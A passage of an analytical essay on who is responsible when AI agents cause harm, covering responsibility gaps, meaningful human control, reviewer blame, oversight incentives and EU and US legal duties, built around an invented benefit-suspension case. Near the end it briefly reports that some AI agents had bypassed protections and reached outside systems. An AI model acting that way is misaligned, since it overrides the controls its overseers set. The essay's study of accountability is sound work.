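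The agency could reduce these risks by storing only hashes for routine checks and keeping full copies when the agent proposes to take something away from a claimant. It could restrict access to those copies to appeals and audits, then delete them once the deadline for challenges has passed. Some errors would become untraceable, such as those in checks that led to no proposal, but that seems acceptable if it avoids keeping a second copy of every claimant's bank records. A law requiring full provenance for every step would be hard to justify, but there is a strong case for requiring it for harmful actions, because the claimant cannot collect the evidence and the agency has little reason to volunteer it.

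### What a full record leaves open

Hu and colleagues propose to measure a party's causal contribution by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise:

contribution = chance of the harm as events went − chance of the harm without that party's decisions.

Suppose the wrongful suspension in the invented case was almost certain as things stood. If the claimant's record had shown the right wages, the chance would have been close to zero, so the payroll body's contribution is nearly 100 percentage points. Without the fraud score, the agent might have proposed the suspension half the time, so the vendor's contribution is about 50 points. The contributions add up to more than 100 points because several things had to go wrong together.

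How much the caseworker contributed to the suspension depends on whom they are compared with. A colleague with the same 90 seconds would almost certainly have approved it too, so by that comparison the contribution is about zero. It rises to 80 percentage points if the комparison is with a colleague who had 20 minutes and the bank records, and who might have refused four times out of five. Both calculations use the same complete record, and no log shows which comparison is right. To choose between them, someone has to decide what the agency was entitled to expect of a caseworker.

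The measure also has trouble with harms that have two causes, each sufficient on its own. If a separate mistake in the bank feed would have led to the suspension anyway, correcting only one of the errors would not have prevented it, so both organisations score zero. When responsibility falls on no individual party, Hu and colleagues would assign it to institutions that could have closed the gap and did not. This again requires deciding what those institutions should have done.

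Hu and colleagues' method counts a party as responsible only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They accept that technical systems cannot settle what was foreseeable, who had authority or who owed what to whom, and that people have to make these judgements.

A complete record of the invented case would list every step from the payroll body's mistake to the caseworker's approval. The approval would have the caseworker's name on it, while most other entries would have only the name of an organisation or a program.

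## Whether anyone is responsible, and when the reviewer takes the blame

Only the caseworker's name appears on the suspension, so an investigator will be tempted to blame them. Some philosophers argue that AI systems can cause harm for which nobody is morally responsible, and they would call it unfair to blame the caseworker or anyone else.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts with how people assign blame for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, a person who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

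Machines that learn do not fit this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an expensive meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. The delay is not a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

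The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could foresee what it would do.
2. When a machine learns, neither its maker nor its operator has enough control or foresight.
3. Nobody else has enough either, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

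Matthias considers and rejects human review as a way to make someone responsible. He imagines a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no pathologist. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if an expert were available, nobody would need the program. This argument is less convincing for a benefit agency, which does have caseworkers. Still, an agency that gave every file a full 20-minute review would save little by buying an AI agent.

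Matthias wrote about machines that continue to learn while in use. Many AI agents don't, because their developers keep the underlying model fixed between updates. But as *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* notes, later authors have extended the argument to systems that are merely too opaque or too complex to predict, which would include most agents.

### The older problem of many hands

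In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Computers make this worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

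A thorough investigation could find the people to blame in a problem of many hands, but not in a responsibility gap, where nobody is to blame.

The suspended benefit is mostly a case of many hands, in which several people made ordinary decisions with predictable risks. Someone at the payroll body wrote the rule that matched the wages to the wrong person, someone at the software company let the agent count one error twice, and someone at the agency decided that caseworkers should clear 40 files an hour.

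A real gap in responsibility would require a more unusual case. Suppose the agent starts treating claimants who upload blurred photos as dishonest, although nobody told it to and careful tests before launch showed no sign of it.

### Three replies

Even in the case of the blurred photos, the agency chose to use the agent. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports the view that people become responsible by deploying a system they neither understand nor control. The agency controlled which decisions the agent prepared and whether anyone phoned the claimant before the money stopped.

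Matthias partly accepts this, saying in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate question from who is responsible for the lost half hour, and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. The agency, by contrast, could have let caseworkers decide.

The second reply is that anyone could have predicted that an agent looking for hidden income would sometimes accuse honest people, even if nobody could have predicted what happened with the blurred photos. A restaurant that leaves chicken out overnight cannot know which customer will fall ill, but it is still to blame. Matthias argues that this kind of foresight is not enough. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help settle who is responsible. But if responsibility required foreseeing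 the particular event, the restaurant would not be to blame either.

This reply may not hold if the agency had reduced the risk of false accusations as far as anyone could reasonably expect. There might then be no one to blame for those that remained. Similarly, a hospital that gives a good vaccine knows that about one patient in a million will react badly, and nobody blames it for the reaction. But this gap in responsibility would have little to do with AI. Matthias himself describes a Mars rover that falls into a hole because its operator on Earth is steering through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay. No one is at fault in that case, and society bears the loss.

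Third, people can take on responsibility in advance. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes assigning it to those who design or use the technology. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* has a version called strict moral answerability, under which whoever sets an agent to work owes an explanation for what it does, even if they did nothing wrong, because they had a chance to take precautions beforehand.

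This ensures the claimant has someone to turn to, but it does not identify anyone to blame. The agency's head of payments can promise to explain and correct every wrongful suspension without being to blame for the ones she could not have prevented.

### Whether the gap matters

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that there is no gap if responsibility can be traced to a human. If it cannot, and machines are not fit to be blamed, then nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one.

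The second half of this argument needs a distinction between punishment and explanation. A claimant who has lost her income can reasonably want an explanation even if nobody is guilty, though it may be a mistake to demand that someone be punished when nobody deserves it.

Peter Königs accepts more of the argument but asks why a gap would be a problem. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) say he holds that existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty. That depends on the institutions, which Matthias has since turned to. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

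Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) separate four gaps:

- a culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame for the harm
- a moral accountability gap, where the people involved cannot explain the system's behaviour to those it affects
- a public accountability gap, where officials cannot explain it to the public
- an active responsibility gap, where the people who build and use the system do not recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm

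Matthias's argument is about the culpability gap, which might never close in the case of the blurred photos. The agency could still close the two accountability gaps by keeping proper records, and the last gap by assigning someone to look for odd patterns in the agent's proposals. Claimants would probably benefit more from these measures than from having someone to blame.

### Meaningful human control

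Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, want engineers to design systems that prevent responsibility gaps. They define "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, as requiring more than a human in the loop, who may only be pushing a button whenever a light goes on. They set two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

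A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The invented benefit agent has the same fault. The agency stops a payment because the claimant is hiding income. If the wages on the record are someone else's, that reason no longer applies, but the agent still proposes the suspension because it responds to an entry in the payroll feed, much as the program responded to snow.

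Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only a reasonable threshold of reliability, so one wrongful suspension does not prove that the agency has lost control. But the agent cannot detect this type of error, even though comparing the payroll feed with the bank feed would often reveal it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve bad ends. An agent could meet the condition by faithfully carrying out a minister's wish to suspend as many people as possible.

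The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to be responsible for it. Responsibility can be traced to an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

Responsibility can also pass to other people. Airliners have systems that steer them away from a collision, and pilots can override these. A pilot should check before the flight that the equipment will allow them to do their duty. If they skip the check and then can't override the system, they may be responsible for a crash. If the check could not have revealed the problem, responsibility may pass to the designers or inspectors the pilot had to rely on.

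*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a reviewer who gets through 300 proposals a day does not meet the tracing condition. The invented caseworker at the benefit agency, who reviews 240 a day, is hardly better able to meet it. The software company's engineers know how the agent combines evidence, but may not know how often the payroll feed mixes people up. The agency's data staff may know how often that happens, but not how the agent combines evidence.

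If no single person understands both, the agent fails the condition. This does not excuse everyone, because the head of payments could have asked both questions before launch, just as the driver could have stayed sober.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further than Matthias and prove that, under certain conditions, there is no acceptable way to assign responsibility. Their theorem concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. For example, an agent might adjust its proposals to what caseworkers approve, while the caseworkers adjust to its proposals. The theorem also assumes that the loop settles into a stable pattern, and that each agent acts partly as its supervisor would want and partly on a policy of its own, which uses information the supervisor cannot see.

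An agent's autonomy is the share of its behaviour that comes from its own policy, multiplied by the share of its beliefs that is independent of its supervisor's beliefs. If these shares are 0.8 and 0.75, its autonomy is 0.6.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four requirements for sharing out responsibility:

1. Only parties that had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
2. No party's share is larger than the probability with which it could foresee that type of outcome.
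3. At least one party gets more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

The proof is short. Take an outcome that only the parties in the loop can affect. By the first requirement, only they can have a share. The more autonomous the agents, the less anyone in the loop can foresee, and Tibebu and Shemtaga show that each party's foresight is at most 1 − A, where A is the autonomy of the least autonomous agent in the loop. With n parties, the shares therefore add up to at most n × (1 − A). To reach 100%, this has to be at least 1, so

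A ≤ 1 − 1/n.

Above that limit, called the Accountability Horizon, the requirements contradict each other. In a loop of one caseworker and one agent, the limit is 0.5. If the agent's autonomy is 0.6, each can bear at most 40% of the responsibility, and nobody bears the remaining 20%.

The theorem does not apply to the invented case as it stands, because the agent does not adapt to the caseworkers' decisions. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that most uses the AI Act currently covers also lack this feedback loop.

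Where there is a loop, the result depends heavily on the second requirement, which is far too strict. Suppose a driver races down a residential street, knowing that there is a 1% chance of hitting a child, and hits one. By this rule, she bears at most 1% of the responsibility, and 99% is left over, even though no AI is involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such results below the limit by assuming that the foresight of everyone who contributed adds up to at least 100%, which is not true in the driver's case.

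The theorem's choice of outcome is also a problem. By definition, nobody outside the loop can affect that outcome, so the company that built the agent and the official who bought it get no share, even though the loop would not exist without their decisions. They are the people the first reply to Matthias points to.

Weakening the definition of accountability can avoid the theorem's conclusion, as its authors partly recognise. Leaving some responsibility unassigned only moves the limit, which rises from 0.5 to 0.75 with two parties and half the responsibility assigned. But if a group can be responsible as a whole, the impossibility result no longer holds. Courts already do something similar when they hold each of several defendants liable for all of an indivisible harm.

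Accountability in the ordinary sense is not divided into shares, so the agency and the software company can each owe the claimant a full explanation. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran simulations on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that these check only that the mathematics is consistent. The theorem is a good reason not to divide moral responsibility into percentages, but it does not show that nobody is responsible for what agents do.

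### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system fails, people usually blame someone, often the person who was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator who had little control over a failure can take the blame for it, which protects the system and the company behind it.

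In a well-known example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Police said she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not plan for a pedestrian to cross there. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for when the computer was driving. Some months before the crash, it had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

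The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the US, named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation.

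Vasquez was partly responsible, because she could have braked and her whole job was to watch the road. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and Uber could have known that. A single driver with nothing to do for hours is a weak safeguard, and when it failed, only the driver faced criminal charges.

The benefit agency's caseworker has a better excuse, because 90 seconds of careful reading would probably not have revealed the error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that a system that relies on such a reviewer is designed "for blame rather than for control". On this view, a long series of approvals is evidence that the oversight has failed, and the remedy is to fix the agent's reasoning where the error entered.

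Legal duties to provide oversight may add to the problem. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Melanie Fink's analysis of Article 14 of the AI Act, in which she warns that the overseer could become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they cannot realistically prevent. The more an organisation relies on its overseers, the less it may do about other safeguards.

According to the JOLT Digest, published by Harvard's law and technology journal, reviewers are blamed for ignoring the data if they disregard the AI before a tragedy, but are also blamed if they follow it and it discriminates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviewed the agent's work, so it is uncertain how courts will treat such reviewers.

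### How penalties can weaken review

An agency that wants more careful reviews might punish caseworkers for careless ones. Whether this works depends partly on how often the agency then audits their files. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models one party that does a task and another that decides how often to audit the work. Both parties are AI models, but the paper draws on older "inspection games" about people, and the same reasoning applies to a caseworker and an agency.

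Suppose that skimming a file saves the caseworker effort worth €1, and that the penalty is €20 if an auditor catches it. Skimming pays if the agency audits fewer than 5% of files, because the expected penalty is then below €1. Each audit costs the agency €20, and the agency gains €100 from finding a skimmed file, so audits pay only if caseworkers skim more than 20% of files. If the agency audits 5% of files and caseworkers skim 20%, neither side gains by changing its behaviour.

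Now the agency raises the penalty to €100. At first the caseworkers read everything, so audits find nothing and the agency cuts them back. Once it audits fewer than 1% of files, caseworkers again gain more from skimming than they expect to lose in penalties, so they skim more until audits are worthwhile.

| | Penalty of €20 | Penalty of €100 |
|---|---|---|
| Files the agency audits | 5% | 1% |
| Files the caseworkers skim | 20% | 20% |
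| Files where an audit finds skimming | 1% | 0.2% |

The higher penalty leaves caseworkers as careless as before, and the agency now corrects a fifth as many of their lapses. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. In laboratory experiments, harsher punishment reduced inspections but also deterred people more than the theory predicts, so a real penalty would probably do some good. The paradox also arises only if the agency can cut its audits. A law that fixed the audit rate, or an outside auditor paid separately for finding lapses, could prevent it.

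A second difficulty arises as the agent improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models reviewers whose effort helps only when the AI has made a mistake. It is about pay, but the same arithmetic applies to penalties. If careful reading costs the caseworker €1 of effort and catches 60% of errors, the penalty for missing an error has to be at least

€1 ÷ (share of proposals that are wrong × 0.6).

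That is about €33 when 5% of proposals are wrong, €167 when 1% are, and €1,667 when 0.1% are. The last figure is more than a week's wages for someone who earns €30 an hour. The penalty would have to be higher if some errors went undetected. Naito (2026) argues in *The Supervision Paradox* that many will, because people who read a lot of AI output come to see its patterns as normal and stop noticing its errors. This is plausible but mostly untested.

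If the agency punishes only wrongful suspensions, a caseworker who fears punishment can avoid it by refusing every proposal, which is easier than reading each one carefully. Doctors may react similarly. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models doctors who are liable when an AI's errors fall mainly on a disadvantaged group of patients. These doctors may use the AI less overall, and at some levels of liability they rely on it less for the patients the rule is meant to protect.

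By contrast, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who decides whether to use an AI system and whether to check its answer. If the expert is liable for any harm, they check exactly when checking is worthwhile for society. If the developer is liable, the expert may use the AI partly to shift the blame. But making the expert liable gives the developer no reason to make the AI more accurate, so De Chiara and colleagues favour it only where it leads the expert to check.

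The two sets of results fit together once it is clear who corresponds to whom. The expert in this model chose the AI and decides how much time to spend on checking. At the benefit agency, the agency made both choices. The model is therefore an argument for putting pressure on the agency, and gives little support to fining a caseworker who cannot slow down. (Who should compensate the claimant is a further question.)

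### When it is fair to blame a reviewer

A reviewer who met all the conditions for a substantive review and still approved an obvious error deserves blame. Most reviewers meet only some of the conditions, so it is fair to blame them only for failing to use what they had.

The caseworker decided only how to use the 90 seconds, so it is fair to compare them with an equally rushed colleague, and they deserve little or no blame for the suspension. Because the agency set the time limit, it should be compared with an agency that gave its staff enough time and the bank records. Such an agency would probably have prevented the suspension.

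How much a reviewer is to blame for automation bias also depends on its cause. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the bias has organisational causes, which the deployer controls, as well as individual and design causes. A caseworker who trusts the AI agent too much because the agency praises its accuracy and rushes every review is less to blame than one who does so out of laziness.

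Small changes to the case would change the verdict. If the screen had warned the caseworker that no wages from this employer ever reached the claimant's account, and the agency allowed ten minutes for such files, a caseworker who approved the suspension without phoning would be at fault. A caseworker who approved files while watching television would be to blame for neglecting the job, but not for the claimant's loss if careful reading would not have caught the error.

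Reviewers also have something like the pilot's duty to check the equipment. A caseworker who realises that 90 seconds is too short to review a case should say so. If she tells her manager and nothing changes, some of the responsibility for what follows shifts from her to the manager. If she says nothing because the last person to complain lost their job, it is hard to blame her.

An agency could protect claimants by giving caseworkers fewer choices, for example by blocking approval when the payroll and bank records disagree. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma in this approach, since restricting overseers may make the outcome safer but undermine the moral responsibility that was a reason for having them. For the claimant, the safer outcome is surely worth more. But an agency that restricts caseworkers this way should stop treating their approval as proof that somebody took responsibility,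 because the official who decided when to block approval made the more important choice.

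## What existing law asks of developers, deployers, data suppliers and users

The caseworker in the invented case may deserve little blame, but several organisations involved in the suspension have legal duties. Their duties depend mostly on what each one does with the agent or its data. One company can have several roles, and it can take on another by changing how it sells or uses the agent.

### The model developer

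Most agents run on a language model that another company trained. Suppose the software company in the invented case pays for access to such a model. Nannini and colleagues explain that the EU then regulates the model and the agent separately, and the duties for each can fall on different companies.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks. Its developer has to document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The most capable models count as posing systemic risk, and their developers also have to test for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can designate other models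 too, and notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The developer answers to the Commission, which can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company that builds the agent, not the developer, is responsible for checking how well the model works for a particular purpose, such as telling apart two people with similar names in a payroll feed. If the developer also sells a finished agent for checking benefit claims, it is the provider of a high-risk system too and has both sets of duties.

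### The agent provider

Before selling a high-risk agent, the provider must assess and reduce its risks, document how it works, write instructions and confirm that it meets the Act's requirements. For Annex III uses other than biometrics, the provider does this last check itself, so no outside body has to examine a benefit agent before it goes on sale. Once the agent is on sale, the provider must monitor it, correct faults and report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act's rules for AI systems.

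Article 15 is the provider duty closest to what went wrong in the invented case. It requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings, including those from other systems. A provider that knows its agent will read payroll records should expect some of them to be wrong. An agent that ignores a contradiction between the payroll and bank feeds, and counts one error twice, is arguably not as resilient as it could be. The provider could reply that it never knew where the vendor's fraud score came from, but it could have asked during the risk assessment.

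The provider's duties do not cover how many files the agency gives each caseworker, unless the provider's instructions set a limit. The provider also does not have to correct a payroll feed that someone else runs.

American discrimination law can also reach a software company that is not the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected each time. He sued Workday in 2023. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent" in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The court reasoned that employers had allegedly given Workday the recruiter's traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

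In May 2025 the court allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that its software was used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But if courts uphold the theory, a provider cannot defend itself solely by saying that its customers make the decisions. The theory would not cover a spreadsheet vendor, because a spreadsheet does not take over the recruiter's job.

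### When a customer becomes the provider

The line between provider and deployer can move after the sale. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 25* page shows with the amendments of July 2026, another party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- substantially modifies the system, and it remains high-risk
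- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

If the hypothetical agency only renamed the agent "BenefitCheck", a contract could leave the provider's duties with the software company. The law does not allow this for the other two changes.

The third is the easiest to make by accident. If the software company had sold a general office assistant, and an official at the agency wrote instructions telling it to look for undeclared income, the agency would become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without anyone there realising it. It would then need the risk assessment, technical documentation and conformity check that a software company normally prepares.

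The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but the amended article requires it to give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. It owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the product's terms could be enough to exempt it, which would leave the agency with a provider's duties but without the original provider's knowledge of the product.

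Another paragraph of the article might still help the agency. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI model, tool, service or component used in the system. The agreement must specify the information, access and assistance the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The paragraph has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses. But a supplier that forbade the use is unlikely to sign an agreement to support it, so the agency would do better to buy something else.

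The provider is harder to identify when an agent changes by itself, for example by storing lessons from past cases. Nannini and colleagues treat the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as a problem specific to agents. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has drifted.

### The deployer

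A deployer must assign competent people to oversight, keep logs, follow the system's instructions and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think that even normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority. It must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider.

In the earlier example, the payroll feed put the wrong wages on 200 records in a month. The invented agency would have only a weak argument that it could keep using the agent because the fault was in the feed, since the agent turned the faulty records into proposals to stop people's payments. But the duty to stop using the agent arises only once the agency has reason to suspect a problem.

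Article 26 also covers the data that go into the system. The deployer must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over them, according to the European Commission's page. A payroll record is relevant to a claim, but the provision does not mention accuracy, and the agency does not control what the payroll body writes in the record. The agency arguably exercises some control by choosing to connect the agent to the feed, but a rule about representative data is poorly suited to an error that puts one person's wages on another's record.

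Public authorities have extra duties. They may not use a high-risk system that should be in the EU database but isn't. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, they must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, this duty also applies to private bodies that provide public services, such as housing or healthcare, so an authority does not remove it by outsourcing the work. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong.

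The deployer must tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This duty applies even if a caseworker took the final decision, so it covers decisions that the rules on fully automated decisions do not. Article 86 of the Act also lets people ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. In the invented case, the claimant could learn that the agent had found wages on her record, and reply that they were not hers.

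The agency answers to the market surveillance authority for all this, and to the courts for the suspension. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine public authorities under the Act, so a benefit agency could avoid a fine for a breach that could cost a private insurer millions.

A small Canadian case shows how little a deployer gains by blaming its software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer.

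British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. It understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. The ruling rested on negligence, so a company that had tested its chatbot properly might have won.

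### Controllers and processors

Data protection law uses different roles from the AI Act. A controller decides why and how personal data are processed, and a processor handles them on the controller's behalf. Only people and organisations can hold these roles, so an AI agent cannot be a controller or a processor. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports the Spanish authority's position that an agent may carry out the processing, but the organisation that deploys it and decides its purpose remains responsible for that processing.

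To determine the legal role of each outside service, the AEPD imagines the same work done without an agent. In its example, an agent finds a business trip in an employee's diary, compares hotels, buys tickets and sends the employee an itinerary. An office assistant or a travel agency could do the same, and the legal relationships with the hotel and the airline would not change. The controller should therefore list every outside service the agent uses and ask what role each would have if a person had contacted it. The table applies the AEPD's answers to a benefit agency.

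| What the agent does | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|
| Looks up an office's opening hours without identifying anyone | None |
| Sends a claimant's letter to a language model for a summary | Processor |
| Fetches a claimant's wages from another public body | Separate controller |
| Runs entirely on the software company's servers | Processor, for the agency |

A service's role can change if it uses the data for its own purposes. A model developer that summarises letters for the agency is a processor, but if it also trains its next model on them, it becomes a controller for the training and needs its own legal ground for using the letters. The AEPD expects the agency to read the service's terms for clauses that allow this, and to stop an AI agent from accepting new terms or giving consent without any check.

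Two organisations that together decide the purpose and means of processing personal data are joint controllers, and a person can exercise their rights against either of them. In a 2019 case about an online shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website, the EU's Court of Justice held that the shop was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending the data to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did afterwards. By the same reasoning, the invented agency and the payroll body could be joint controllers for matching wages to claimants if they designed the matching together. If the payroll body only answers requests, each is a controller for its own processing.

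The controller has the most duties. It has to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate, have a legal ground for using the data, and be able to prove that it complies. A processor mainly has to follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure and help the controller meet its duties. In the invented case, the software company would therefore not be responsible for the accuracy of the wage figures, as long as it handled them only on the agency's instructions.

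Britain's ICO takes a similar view. When it opened a call for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026, its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator is looking at developers as well as the organisations that use their agents. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), it had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems.

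Although the principle is clear, it is less clear how to divide the roles in practice. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts five requests about accountability. One asks what developers should tell deployers so that they can set out who is a controller and who is a processor, which suggests that the ICO does not yet have a settled answer. The ICO will use the responses to inform guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

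The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in online advertising, gives a better idea of what the regulator may expect. It finds that organisations now depend more on their suppliers for information about how processing works, and that they need evidence about data sources and controls, not just labels or contractual promises. A vendor's contractual promise of an "accurate and independent" fraud score would not be enough for the invented agency, which would need to know that the score draws on the payroll feed.

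### The data or tool supplier

A company that supplies data to an agent has few duties under the AI Act unless its product is itself an AI system. In the invented case, the vendor is probably a provider because it sells a score intended for decisions about benefits. The payroll body supplies only records, so it would have few duties under the Act.

Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any "service" used in it, but this may not cover the payroll feed. If the agency connects the feed itself, as deployers often do, the payroll body may never deal with the software company that provides the system. Any agreement also has to cover the information and help the provider needs to comply with the Act, which is different from guaranteeing that each record is correct.

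Data protection law does more here. The payroll body is the controller of its own records and has to take reasonable steps to keep them accurate. When it corrects the claimant's record, the GDPR also requires it to tell everyone it sent the wrong wage figures to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The agency should therefore hear about the mistake even if the claimant does not appeal. This helps only if the payroll body notices the mistake and the agency's software can find the decisions that relied on the old record.

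The payroll body does not have to find out how its customers use its wage data, or warn them that a vendor's score reuses the same figures. It is accountable to the data protection authority for its own records.

The United States regulates some data suppliers more directly. Many American benefit agencies check incomes with The Work Number, a payroll database owned by the credit bureau Equifax. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, companies that sell such reports must follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible. Someone who disputes an entry is entitled to an investigation, normally within 30 days, and the employer that reported the wages must take part. An agency that refuses a benefit because of a report must tell the claimant where the report came from. Congress wrote these rules for paper files, but they suit AI agents well because they cover the companies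 and employers that supply the data.

### The individual user

When someone uses an agent at work, the deployer is normally their employer. The caseworker in the invented case uses the agent for the agency, so the agency has the legal duties, and the caseworker answers to the agency as an employee.

People who use agents for personal, non-professional activity are not deployers under the AI Act's definition, which Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, but the company that runs the agent still has to comply with it.

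Contract law gives users less protection. If a man asks his AI agent to book a flight to Rome and it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week, he probably has to pay, because the airline had no reason to doubt the order.

US statutes support the same conclusion. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. Its official comments treat such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. A federal law of 2000 provides that a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

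The statutes do not settle when an action is attributable. Programs in 1999 followed fixed rules, and the drafters commented that courts could interpret the definition to take account of autonomous programs if they appeared. If a user tells an agent to spend no more than €200 and it spends €2,000, the user might argue that the purchase was not their act, and the seller would reply that it could not see the limit. Under ordinary agency law, a principal can be bound when a human representative breaks a private instruction if the principal made the representative seem authorised. Courts may well be no more lenient when the representative is software.

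The 1999 Act lets individuals cancel some mistakes, but only ones they made themselves. A shopper who orders 100 shirts instead of ten from a company's automated system can usually cancel the order by promptly telling the company, if the system gave them no chance to correct it. The rule doesn't cover the man with the wrong ticket, because his agent made the mistake.

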